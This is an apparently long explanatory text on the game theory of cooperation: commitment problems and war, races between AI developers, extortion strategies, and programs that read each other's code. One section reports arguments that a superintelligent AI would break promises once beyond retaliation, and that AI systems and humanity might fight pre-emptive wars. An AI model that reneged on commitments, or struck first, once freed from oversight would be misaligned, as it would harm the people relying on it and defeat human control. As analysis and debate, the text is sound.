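Raising δ increases the left-hand side and reduces the right, so longer horizons again make war more likely. As Fearon points out, war is attractive to B now because of the peace it would later have to accept. Neither side is mistaken about the other, and war can occur even if neither is aggressive and B does not fear a future attack.

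Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that this is one case of a more general rule. Because war is destructive, the two sides have a surplus to divide if they avoid it. Bargaining fails when power shifts, in a single period, by more than the value of that surplus. For very patient players, if war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake and the rising side's chance of victory increases once by Δ, war follows when

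Δ(1−d) > d

If war would destroy 10% of what is at stake, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy 20%, the shift must exceed 25 points. If it would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough.

Peace also fails when a first-strike advantage, substituted for Δ, satisfies the same inequality. A side that keeps negotiating gives the other a chance to attack first, so its own prospects worsen even if nobody's weapons change. Fearon doubts that this advantage often rules out every bargain by itself. He thinks it more often leaves less room for agreement when other disputes are already difficult.

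Some concessions shift power too. A side that gives up a mountain pass becomes easier to attack, so it may have to give up more. Both sides might prefer a single limited transfer to war, but the recipient can't credibly promise not to demand more later.

In all these cases, some bargain exists that both sides would prefer to fighting. Powell shows that this is true even when the prize can't be divided. The sides could draw lots, with the same chances of winning as in a war, and avoid the losses from fighting. But they have no way to make the loser accept the result.

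How often power shifts fast enough is a separate question. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe large and rapid economic shifts as exceedingly rare. New technology may bring faster shifts. On the forum LessWrong, the essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to states approaching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

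Long horizons can also delay agreement when nobody's power is changing. Fearon's (1998) *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* combines two problems that earlier work had usually treated separately. The parties bargain over which agreement to adopt, then enforce it through a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A high δ makes the agreement easier to enforce, but it also raises the value of better terms, so each side has more reason to hold out for them.

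The unequal arrangement described earlier, in which A defects every other round and B always cooperates, shows the size of the effect. Suppose A could get either this arrangement or equal cooperation, and both sides defect until they agree. If A is sure that B will eventually give in, A gains by waiting up to four rounds for the better terms at δ = 0.9, and up to 40 rounds at δ = 0.99. If both sides reason this way, two patient players can go a long time without starting an arrangement they could easily have enforced.

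### What can keep the peace

Secure retaliation is the most direct defense against elimination. A player can hide or disperse its forces so that a surprise attack is less likely to succeed, which lowers q. It can also ensure that some of its forces strike back even if it loses. With q = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, defecting earns 5.6 points more than cooperating, so guaranteed retaliation that takes more than that from the attacker deters it. At δ = 0.99, the retaliation has to take more than 41.6 points, because a more patient attacker gives more weight to gains in later rounds. Lasting damage works better, because if it lowers the attacker's income by more than 0.4 points in every later round, V falls below 3 and a sufficiently patient player will prefer to cooperate.

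In Fearon's analysis of war, both sides will accept a wider range of peaceful bargains when defending is easier than attacking. But retaliation is less useful against a gradual shift in power, because the declining side's forces may become obsolete.

Gradual transfers address that problem. Powell describes a 1996 model by Fearon in which two states divide territory, and the territory a state holds determines its chance of winning a war. If small transfers cause only small changes in that chance, the states never fight. The stronger side asks for a little more each round and always leaves the other just as well off as if it had fought.

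A sudden jump in power can break this sequence, for example when the next piece of territory contains the only river crossing. How large the jump must be depends on who makes the offers. If the dissatisfied side makes them, Powell finds that a jump of any size can lead to war between sufficiently patient states. If the other side makes them and war would destroy 20% of the benefits, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points. Even when gradual transfers prevent a war, they may leave one side with very little.

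If B is about to attack because A is growing stronger, A may also do well to limit its own strength by giving up some of the sources of its new power. Fearon interprets the old European practice of compensation this way. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make matching gains, which reduced the rivals' reason to attack.

Trade can lower V by making a partner worth more alive than conquered. Suppose that in the elimination example an attack always succeeds, but the survivor earns only 2 points a round afterwards because the partner's production has stopped. Cooperation is then worthwhile when δ is at least 2/3, even though the victim cannot retaliate. If the survivor earns 5, as before, cooperation is not worthwhile at any discount factor.

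The protection that trade offers against attack therefore depends on how much of the partner's output the attacker could replace or take over. Two countries that depend on each other's skilled workers have some protection. A country whose main export is oil has less, since a conqueror may be able to pump the oil itself. Trade also creates a weakness that the other side can exploit. Monteiro and Debs cite evidence that trade strengthens peace only when states don't fear that their partners will cut them off.

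### When play changes the payoffs

A defection can also change the game for both players without removing either of them. In *Evolution of Cooperation in Stochastic Games* (2018), Christian Hilbe, Štěpán Šimsa, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Martin Nowak study players who share a resource, such as a fishery or a pasture. Cooperation preserves or improves the resource, which gives the players a more valuable game in later rounds. Defection degrades it and may leave them with a less valuable one.

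The four researchers simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, and found that feedback between players' choices and the resource can greatly increase cooperation. Cooperation was lower when players could reciprocate but defection did not worsen the resource, and when defection worsened the resource but players met only once.

If one defection ruins the resource in the worked example, mutual defection earns 0 points a round from then on instead of 1. V falls from 1 to 0, and the lowest δ that can sustain cooperation falls from 1/2 to 2/5. The defector suffers this loss in addition to the victim's retaliation, and cannot escape the loss by being stronger in a fight.

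Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin reached a more pessimistic result in *Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Games* (2014). In their model, players inherit both strategies and payoffs, which change through mutation and selection. A player can evolve to give its partner a larger benefit, but doing so takes more from its own payoff. In the model, this trade-off often makes cooperation fall sharply. A population's average payoff can fall even as the potential reward for mutual cooperation rises.

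Suppose that cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, while defecting changes neither. Against a grim-trigger player, cooperation is worthwhile when δ is at least c/b. If b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators each earn 2 points a round, and the threshold is 1/3. If b = 10 and c = 6, they each earn 4, but the threshold is 0.6. At δ = 0.5, only the first game can sustain cooperation, although mutual cooperation earns twice as much in the second.

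The two models differ in how the payoffs change. In the 2018 model, a defection damages the resource the defector itself depends on, and this happens while the relationship continues, so the change acts as a punishment. In the 2014 model, payoffs change through selection over many generations, and no individual defector faces a worse game because it defected. As cooperation becomes more productive, it can also require a greater sacrifice, which increases the reward for cheating.

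In the 2018 model, damage to the environment discourages defection only if the defector shares in that damage, so it may not deter powerful players. A fishing fleet that can move to another ocean may ruin the first one and still profit, and a player able to take sole control of the resource has even less reason to cooperate.

### Powerful AI and the promise to cooperate

The dispute over whether people could make lasting agreements with powerful AI systems depends largely on these models. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue the pessimistic side in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine an AI that is still weak enough for people to shut down. It asks permission to grow into a superintelligence, and in return promises to use a large share of the universe's resources to create a future that people would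 like.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to break this promise. By the time the promise came due, nobody could punish the AI, so it would have no practical reason to keep it. They compare this to the last round of a finite game, because a player strong enough to prevent retaliation can see that the game is over. In the elimination example, q is then close to 1 and V is well above the value of cooperating.

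Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a case in which the AI would benefit from an honest bargain. Another developer is two months away from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the first AI. Even then, they argue, people could not tell whether the first AI's commitment would survive its own growth. It might be lying or mistaken about what it would later choose. They compare people to a used-car buyer who can't tell working cars from broken ones. A working car may be worth $10,000 to the buyer, but the seller's assurance that a car works is no reason to pay $8,000 for it. They think two superintelligences could solve this problem by examining each other's decision processes, but that people could not.

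This argument's strategic claim is sound on its assumptions, since a selfish player who has permanently escaped retaliation gains nothing by keeping an old promise. The argument also depends on a prediction that game theory can't settle, namely that training will not produce an AI that values keeping promises for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that human honour evolved as a shortcut that protected people's reputations without their having to calculate the benefits each time, and that AI training is unlikely to find the same shortcut. They allow that weaker AI systems may keep deals, but doubt that the habit would survive a great increase in intelligence.

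In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity. He leaves out far stronger systems because they would lose almost nothing by going to war, and bargaining models would be of little use in analyzing them. His analysis and that of Yudkowsky and Soares therefore apply mostly to different stages of AI development, and both could be right.

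Goldstein still thinks war would be relatively likely. People and AI systems might disagree about who would win, since AI abilities are hard to measure and the two sides would have no earlier wars to learn from. Power could also shift quickly if AI capabilities jumped suddenly or AI systems began to improve themselves. Humanity would then have a reason to attack early, like B in the example above, and the AI systems might anticipate this and strike first.

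Some obvious compromises would themselves change the balance of power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI in every later negotiation, while being granted a right to improve itself would strengthen it. Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities more carefully, limiting how fast they increase and giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions. By Powell's rule, such a limit could prevent war if it kept each shift in power smaller than the surplus from peace. But small shifts add up, so humanity could avoid war at every step and still end up with very little bargaining power, as in the model of gradual territorial concessions.

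In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Goldstein look for a bargain that would remain worthwhile. In their basic model, humanity and a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with human goals) each choose once whether to attack or ignore the other. The payoffs are the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 multiplied by 1,000, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. The two sides could then make many small trades, and either side would lose the continuing income from them if it attacked.

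Whether trade keeps the peace depends on how much it is worth. If trade raised each side's income from 3 to 6 points a round, even a certain and permanent victory worth 5 points a round would not be tempting. But an AI that could take over human resources and do the same work more cheaply might gain more than 6 points a round from victory, and trade would then no longer keep the peace. Property rights could make this happen sooner by helping AI systems accumulate resources. To prevent it, the gains from trading with people would have to grow at least as fast as the gains from replacing them.

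## Models of races: when the fastest defector takes the prize

A player can escape retaliation by winning a race, without attacking anyone. Rival developers of a new technology may compete for years, but if the first to succeed gains a lasting and decisive advantage, the competition ends with that success. A developer that wins by neglecting safety then has little to fear from the rivals it has beaten.

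### A race for one prize

As an illustration, suppose two developers compete for a prize worth B, and each decides once whether to take precautions. A developer that skips them always beats a careful rival, but with probability p its haste causes a disaster that destroys the prize for both. Two developers that make the same choice have equal chances of winning. Each row shows what that choice earns on average:

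| | The rival takes precautions | The rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| **Take precautions** | B/2 | 0 |
| **Skip them** | (1−p)B | (1−p)B/2 |

A careful developer always loses to a careless one, so skipping precautions is the better reply to a rival that skips them. When p is below 1/2, skipping is also the better reply to a careful rival. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by skipping precautions whatever the other does, although both would do better if both were careful.

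When p is above 1/2, the best reply to a careful rival is to be careful too. The game then has two equilibria, one in which both developers take precautions and one in which neither does, and both prefer the first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each would rather hunt the stag, but only if the other does too.

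In a stag hunt, an agreement to be careful needs trust but no threat of retaliation, because neither side gains by breaking it if the other keeps it. In this example, a developer should take precautions only if it thinks the rival will do so with probability at least (1−p)/p, which is 67% when p is 0.6, 33% when p is 0.75 and 11% when p is 0.9. A developer that thinks its rival is as likely to take precautions as not should take them only when p is above 2/3, so two developers this unsure of each other could still race when the chance of disaster is 60%.

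### Near finishes and distant ones

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a race that lasts many rounds. A team that takes precautions needs W rounds to finish, while a team that skips them works s times as fast and needs W/s. In every round the teams divide an income b from their existing products in proportion to their speed, and each careful team pays c for its precautions. The first team to finish wins the prize B, which teams share if they finish together. A team that skips precautions throughout loses everything with probability p. In each round there is also some chance that others discover a team is skipping precautions, in which case it earns nothing that round.

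Teams choose among three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, which is tit for tat applied to precautions. They meet in pairs within a population of 100 and tend to copy strategies that earn more.

Most of the worked cases use b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 points a round, and the income from existing products hardly matters. Two safe teams then average B/2W each per round, while two unsafe teams average (1−p)sB/2W, because they finish sooner but may lose everything. Safety is better for the pair when

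p > 1 − 1/s

Selection requires more. It favours the risk-dominant strategy, the better choice at even odds, and a safe team wins nothing against an unsafe one. Safety is risk dominant only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

At s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where the teams would do better if all were safe but end up unsafe. The zone contains both games from the simple example. Against a safe opponent, a team does better by being unsafe when p is below 1 − 1/(2s), or 67%, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma from 33% to 67%. From 67% to 78%, it is a stag hunt in which selection favours the worse equilibrium.

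Conditional safety doesn't help here, and its threshold is the same as unconditional safety's. When a conditionally safe team sees the first violation, its rival is already ahead. The team can then match the rival's speed but never closes the gap, so the rival takes the whole prize. Retaliation can reduce only the rival's share of the ordinary income.

If the conditional team could catch up and finish level, an unsafe team would earn only (1−p)sB/2W against it. Whenever p exceeds 33%, this is less than the B/2W that two safe teams earn, so conditional safety would instead succeed throughout the dilemma zone. Reciprocity therefore fails in this model both because the prize is large and because a single round's lead decides the winner.

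When the race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only a hundredth of a point per round, and the teams are close to playing an ordinary repeated game. The formulas give these thresholds for the chance of disaster:

| Race, with s = 1.5 | Safety is better for the pair above | Selection favours always safe above | Selection favours conditionally safe above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near finish | 33% | 78% | 78% |
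| Distant finish, no chance of discovery | 50% | 64% | 25% |
| Distant finish, 50% chance of discovery each round | 33% | 0% | 17% |

If unsafe development has no chance of being discovered, a team that stays safe against an unsafe rival earns 0.6 points a round, while a conditional team responds by skipping precautions too and earns about 2. Its retaliation also lowers the unsafe team's income from 2.4 points to 2, before allowing for disaster. With a 60% chance of disaster, conditional safety overtakes unsafe development when the race lasts more than about 2,860 rounds. At that length, the prize is worth 3.5 points a round, close to the 4 points a round that the teams divide from existing products.

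The 25% threshold makes conditional safety look better than it should, because the payoff table assigns a conditional team no risk of disaster even after it starts skipping precautions itself. In another version of the model, where a disaster ruins both teams, the threshold rises to 50%.

Han and colleagues also conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking. When the end of the race is distant and unsafe behavior would never be detected, teams facing a 30% risk of disaster tend to take precautions, though they would earn more on average if none of them did. But this calculation counts only the teams' earnings. If a disaster would also harm the public, society should prefer precautions at a lower level of risk.

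Getting caught skipping precautions has almost no effect when the finish is near, because the team can still win the prize even if it loses income for many rounds. A penalty that took away the prize would have a much larger effect. In the simple example with a 10% chance of disaster, a team does worse by skipping precautions against a careful rival if the chance of disqualification is above 44%.

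Adding teams makes safety harder to sustain. With five teams and the finish close, the risk above which safety is better for the group stays at 33%, but the risk above which selection favours safety rises from 78% to 94%. A larger group is more likely to include a careless team, and one careless team is enough to beat all the careful ones.

The model keeps the length of the race fixed, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong. If discovering unsafe work delayed every team, for example by reducing public trust in AI, careless teams would have further to go and reciprocity would have more time to work.

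### Close rivals and what they know

In Han's model a team either takes precautions or skips them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose a level of precaution, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Each team also has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and μ. Its score is its ability minus its level of precaution, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's level of precaution, and otherwise causes a disaster.

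A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1−e to every other team, where e measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. At e = 0, teams don't care who succeeds, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, a small cut in precautions raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n with n teams. Weighing these two effects, each team sets its precautions at μ/(en), or at 1, which is complete safety, if μ/(en) is higher than that. Teams are more careful when ability matters more (higher μ), and less careful when they have more rivals (higher n) or care more about who wins (higher e).

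The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when μ = 2, so that ability can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any ability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know every ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
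| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger in this model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers could lower it by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging, which would also reduce the number of teams.

More surprisingly, information about abilities can make the race in this model more dangerous, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks. When all abilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it can't take more precautions than its lead divided by e without giving the second team a reason to take more risks and overtake it. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a precaution level of 0.3, leaving a 70% chance of disaster. The race is therefore most dangerous when the leading teams know they are close.

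The results on information and the number of teams have exceptions. When ability matters little and enmity is low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if all abilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. More teams can also reduce the danger when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

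Inspection can still be useful. In the model, information about teams' ability increases the danger, but a conditional agreement depends on information about their precautions. If an inspector could confirm that every team was taking precautions while keeping secret how close each was to finishing, inspection would support the agreement without encouraging weak teams to gamble.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

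*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, quotes two writers who think a treaty to prevent a race would fail. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that such a treaty would be extremely unstable. If a lead of a few months could become permanent, each side would be tempted to break the treaty and would fear that the other was about to. Hunter Ash argues that advanced AI, unlike nuclear weapons, can't be built without being used, so a country that has held back can't retaliate after a rival succeeds. Deterrence would then work only if the chance of catastrophe were well above 50%.

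The essay answers with a simple model. If neither side builds a superintelligence, both get 0. Winning with an AI that stays under control is worth W, and losing to such an AI costs the same amount. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability p, both sides lose D. A side that builds alone expects (1−p)W − pD, so it would rather hold back if the other does when

p > W/(W + D)

The race is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and a stag hunt above it. Ash's figure of 50% is correct if losing control is only as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay points out that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more.

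The cost of losing to the rival does not affect the threshold, as the essay also notes, because that cost is irrelevant to a side that knows the other will hold back. But it strongly affects how much trust each side needs. Suppose p is 20% and losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. With the essay's payoffs, each side should hold back if it is at least 44% sure that the other will. If losing to the rival is as bad as losing control, the figure rises to 80%. Fear of the rival can therefore keep both sides racing even when the game is a stag hunt.

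The model also assumes that both sides agree about the danger, but they may not. Suppose again that the threshold is 10%. A government that puts the risk at 5% will build regardless of what its rival does. A rival that puts it at 30% would prefer that neither built, but if it knows what the first government believes, its best reply is to build too, so one confident government can start a race that leaves both worse off.

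Leaders also differ in how much they value winning. A commenter on the essay suggests that a leader might expect a superintelligence to stop ageing, which would greatly raise that leader's W. The author replies that government leaders, at least, don't yet appear to take this into account.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, criticise the case for racing on its own terms. They start from its two main assumptions. The first is that a superintelligence would give the first state to build one a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The second is that states understand this and put their own survival first. From these assumptions they derive three dangers for a state that races:

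- Its rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack before it was finished, as in the earlier models of shifting power.
- The advantage would be decisive only if the AI's abilities grew very fast, which is also when the developers would be most likely to lose control of it. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten the state that built it too.
- Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge of the system would gain the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens. A country that raced to protect democracy could lose it by winning.

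Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 when both race and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it is just over 11% sure that the other will, so even poor verification would be enough. They expect verification to be practical because a superintelligence project would need very large data centers that inspectors could distinguish from ordinary commercial ones. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to train such systems with less computing power or across many sites.

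Elsewhere, the same paper gives an example that points the other way. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. A state that cares only about survival would then build. Restraint would be the better choice only if the United States were at least 90% sure that China would hold back.

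The difference between 11% and 90% is the main point in dispute. Both examples are stag hunts, so cooperation could last in either, but it could survive much cheating or secrecy only in the first. The Manhattan Trap argument gives good reasons to think that winning is worth less than advocates of racing suppose. It gives much weaker reasons to think that a state could safely trust a rival when being wrong would mean permanent defeat.

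### Offers to slow down together

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies describe strong competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing the whole field. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientist of OpenAI.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, each requiring a different degree of cooperation. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, whatever its competitors did. The second step, limiting the pace of progress, would need agreement among companies in democratic countries, and the third would need agreement with other governments. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just told his staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other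 leading laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). He then promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Constantin also reports that Amodei wants an exemption from US antitrust law so that the companies can coordinate.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation and described further steps that Anthropic was taking alone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).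 *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) criticizes the 14-day wait as hopelessly short for the danger Amodei describes.

We would expect a gap between the two waiting periods from a conditional cooperator in a close race. Amodei wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one of them could lose the lead by delaying for long. But we cannot tell from the offers which game the companies are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would welcome a rule that bound everyone but would break a voluntary agreement. In a stag hunt, it would keep even a voluntary agreement if it could see that the others were keeping it. The evaluators could eventually provide better evidence by showing whether companies keep promises that nobody can enforce.

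### When speed beats reciprocity

Retaliation cannot deter a developer from skipping precautions when three conditions hold together:

- The finish is near and the prize is large compared with what the rivals could earn by continuing to compete.
- A small lead is enough to win, so a rival that responds to the first violation can't catch up.
- The winner keeps the prize even if others later discover how it won.

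The danger of a disaster may still be enough to make developers careful. It fails to do so in either of these cases:

- At least one leading developer thinks the risk is low enough, or the prize valuable enough, to race against a rival it knows to be careful.
- All of them would prefer to be careful together, but they are not sure enough of one another. More competitors, greater hostility and a higher cost of losing all raise the confidence they need.

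## Models of commitment: extortion and agents that read each other's code

A developer that wins a race escapes retaliation because the contest is over. Even in a game that continues indefinitely, a player can force a lopsided outcome by committing to its behaviour in advance and leaving the other player to adapt. Highly capable agents may be unusually good at making such commitments and at predicting what others will do. Either ability can help an agent exploit others or cooperate with them.

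### How one player can dictate the terms

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that one player can claim a larger share of the gains from a repeated prisoner's dilemma, whatever the other player does. Researchers had studied the game for decades and generally assumed no simple strategy could do this.

Press and Dyson's strategies depend only on the last round. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each way that round could have gone. An extortionate strategy sets them so that, over a long game,

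own average score − P = χ × (other's average score − P)

The extortion factor χ (chi) is a number above 1 that the extortioner chooses. At χ = 3, the extortioner gains three points above the mutual-defection payoff for every point its opponent gains above it.

One strategy that does this starts from the rule "repeat your own last move" and then shifts the chance of cooperating according to how the last round divided the points:

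| Last round | Extortioner's points above P, minus 3 × the opponent's | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

Each shift is 1/26 of the number in the middle column. Over a long game the shifts must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. So the numbers in the middle column must also average zero, which is the extortion equation. This argument doesn't depend on the opponent's strategy, so the equation holds however the opponent plays.

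The opponent's best reply is to cooperate in every round. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so the opponent earns about 1.91 points a round and the extortioner about 3.73. If the opponent always defects, both players earn 1. Tit for tat also earns 1, because it forces the two average scores to be equal, and equal scores satisfy the extortion equation only at 1.

A greedier extortioner gets more from an opponent that gives in, but the opponent has less reason to give in. At χ = 10, the extortioner scores 4.13 and the opponent scores 1.31. As χ grows without limit, the opponent's score falls toward 1, which it could have earned by defecting.

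A longer memory doesn't let the opponent escape extortion either. Press and Dyson prove that against a player who reacts only to the last round, any strategy with a longer memory produces the same scores as some strategy that also looks back only one round. Remembering more may help a player recognise extortion, but that is useful only if the player can then persuade the extortioner to change.

### Giving in and refusing

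Some opponents adapt by making small changes to their strategy and keeping those that raise their own score. Press and Dyson simulated ten such opponents against an extortioner with χ = 5. All ten ended up cooperating fully, which gave each of them 1.59 points a round and the extortioner 3.94. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens, but they found no exception in a much larger number of runs.

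An opponent that understands that the extortioner has a strategy, and might change it, can also refuse to cooperate until the terms improve. The repeated game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a prize and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. At χ = 3, the opponent loses 0.91 points a round by refusing and the extortioner loses 2.73, so the extortioner has good reason to lower its demand.

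But refusal achieves nothing if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and, in Press and Dyson's phrase, "gone to lunch". An opponent who sees this and cares only about its own score will give in. Understanding the other player therefore protects a victim only while that player can still be persuaded, so an extortioner can gain by making itself unable to respond.

The victim can also make itself unable to respond. People often refuse to give in to extortion, and Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, looked for fixed strategies that would make refusal effective. They found several kinds of "unbending" strategy, against which an extortioner earns most by offering an equal split. Suppose a player adopts a generous strategy that always leaves its own score twice as far below 3 points a round as its opponent's. An extortioner earns 2.2 points a round against it by playing χ = 3 and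 2.11 by playing χ = 5, but would earn 3 by settling for equality. The unbending player earns only 1.4 or 1.22 while the extortion lasts, so it benefits only if its opponent learns to stop extorting.

If both players commit to extortionate strategies, neither gains anything. Each demands three times the other's gain, and both demands can be met only if both gains are zero, so each player gets 1 point a round. This also limits how far extortion can spread by imitation.

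Extortion is less reliable when a defector's gain is smaller than the harm it does. If T + S is less than 2P, both players' average scores can fall below P, and under the extortion equation the extortioner's score then falls further. Chen and Fu show that extortioners can do worse than their opponents in such games. The earlier example with a sucker's payoff of −15 is such a game, so players who can greatly harm each other may find this kind of extortion unattractive.

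Press also saw a cooperative use for these strategies. Some of them fix the opponent's score instead of the ratio between the scores. A player who cooperates with probability 3/4 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after exploiting the opponent and 1/4 otherwise gives every opponent exactly 2 points a round. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an online exchange, Press proposed a treaty in which each player sets the other's score at 3. If one player's score drops, that player may lower the other's by the same amount for the same length of time. Secret defection gains nothing, since neither player can raise its own score. But the penalty comes later, so it doesn't deter a player that can end the game or disable its partner first.

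### Programs that read each other's code

If players could inspect each other's strategies before moving, they could respond to a planned defection before it happened. Game theorists study this with program games, in which each player submits a computer program that receives the other programs' source code and then chooses the player's move. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium for a set of programs in which no player would gain by changing only their own.

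The simplest cooperative program, which researchers call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two players who submit CliqueBot each get 3 points. If one of them submits anything else, CliqueBot defects, and that player gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even in a single round, and it doesn't depend on the players being patient or able to retaliate after a defection.

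Exact matching is brittle, however. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs will defect if their code differs only by a comment, which has no effect on how the program runs. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compare a population of CliqueBots to a war between incompatible cliques. A list of acceptable programs would help a little, but someone would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

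Running the other program to see what it does seems more flexible. But if each program starts by running the other, neither ever finishes.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues describe FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no other program can exploit FairBot.

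Suppose two teams write FairBots separately, A and B. Each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks like a recipe for stalemate. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows otherwise. If a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. The argument for cooperation then runs as follows:

1. Let M be the statement "A and B both cooperate".
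2. If M had a proof, A could find it and would know that B cooperates, so A would cooperate. B would cooperate for the same reason. M would then be true.
3. Step 2 depends only on the code of the two programs, which both can read. The proof system can therefore prove "if M has a proof, then M is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, M has a proof.
5. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

Löb's theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself, in this case "If this sentence has a proof, both programs will cooperate." Suppose the sentence has a proof. The system can check this proof and then prove that both programs will cooperate. The programs find that second proof and cooperate. We have shown that if the sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate, which is the sentence we started with. So it has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

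In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, and around 95% wrongly predicted that the programs would defect.

Barasz and colleagues work mainly with programs that can search through proofs of any length. Critch and colleagues prove the same result for programs with a high enough limit on proof length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) presents a computer-checked version of this theory.

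Critch and colleagues also study the opposite default, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other if their limit on proof length is high enough, even though the program seems kinder than FairBot because it never exploits anyone. The earlier argument applies, with "defect" in place of "cooperate", so the proof that both will defect causes them to defect.

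With a limit of ten characters, neither copy could prove anything, and both would cooperate. A greater ability to analyze each other's code destroys cooperation between these two programs, but makes it possible between two FairBots, because FairBot defects until it has proof that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues draw the lesson that institutions about to open their procedures to each other should first adopt policies of cooperating once they know the other side will.

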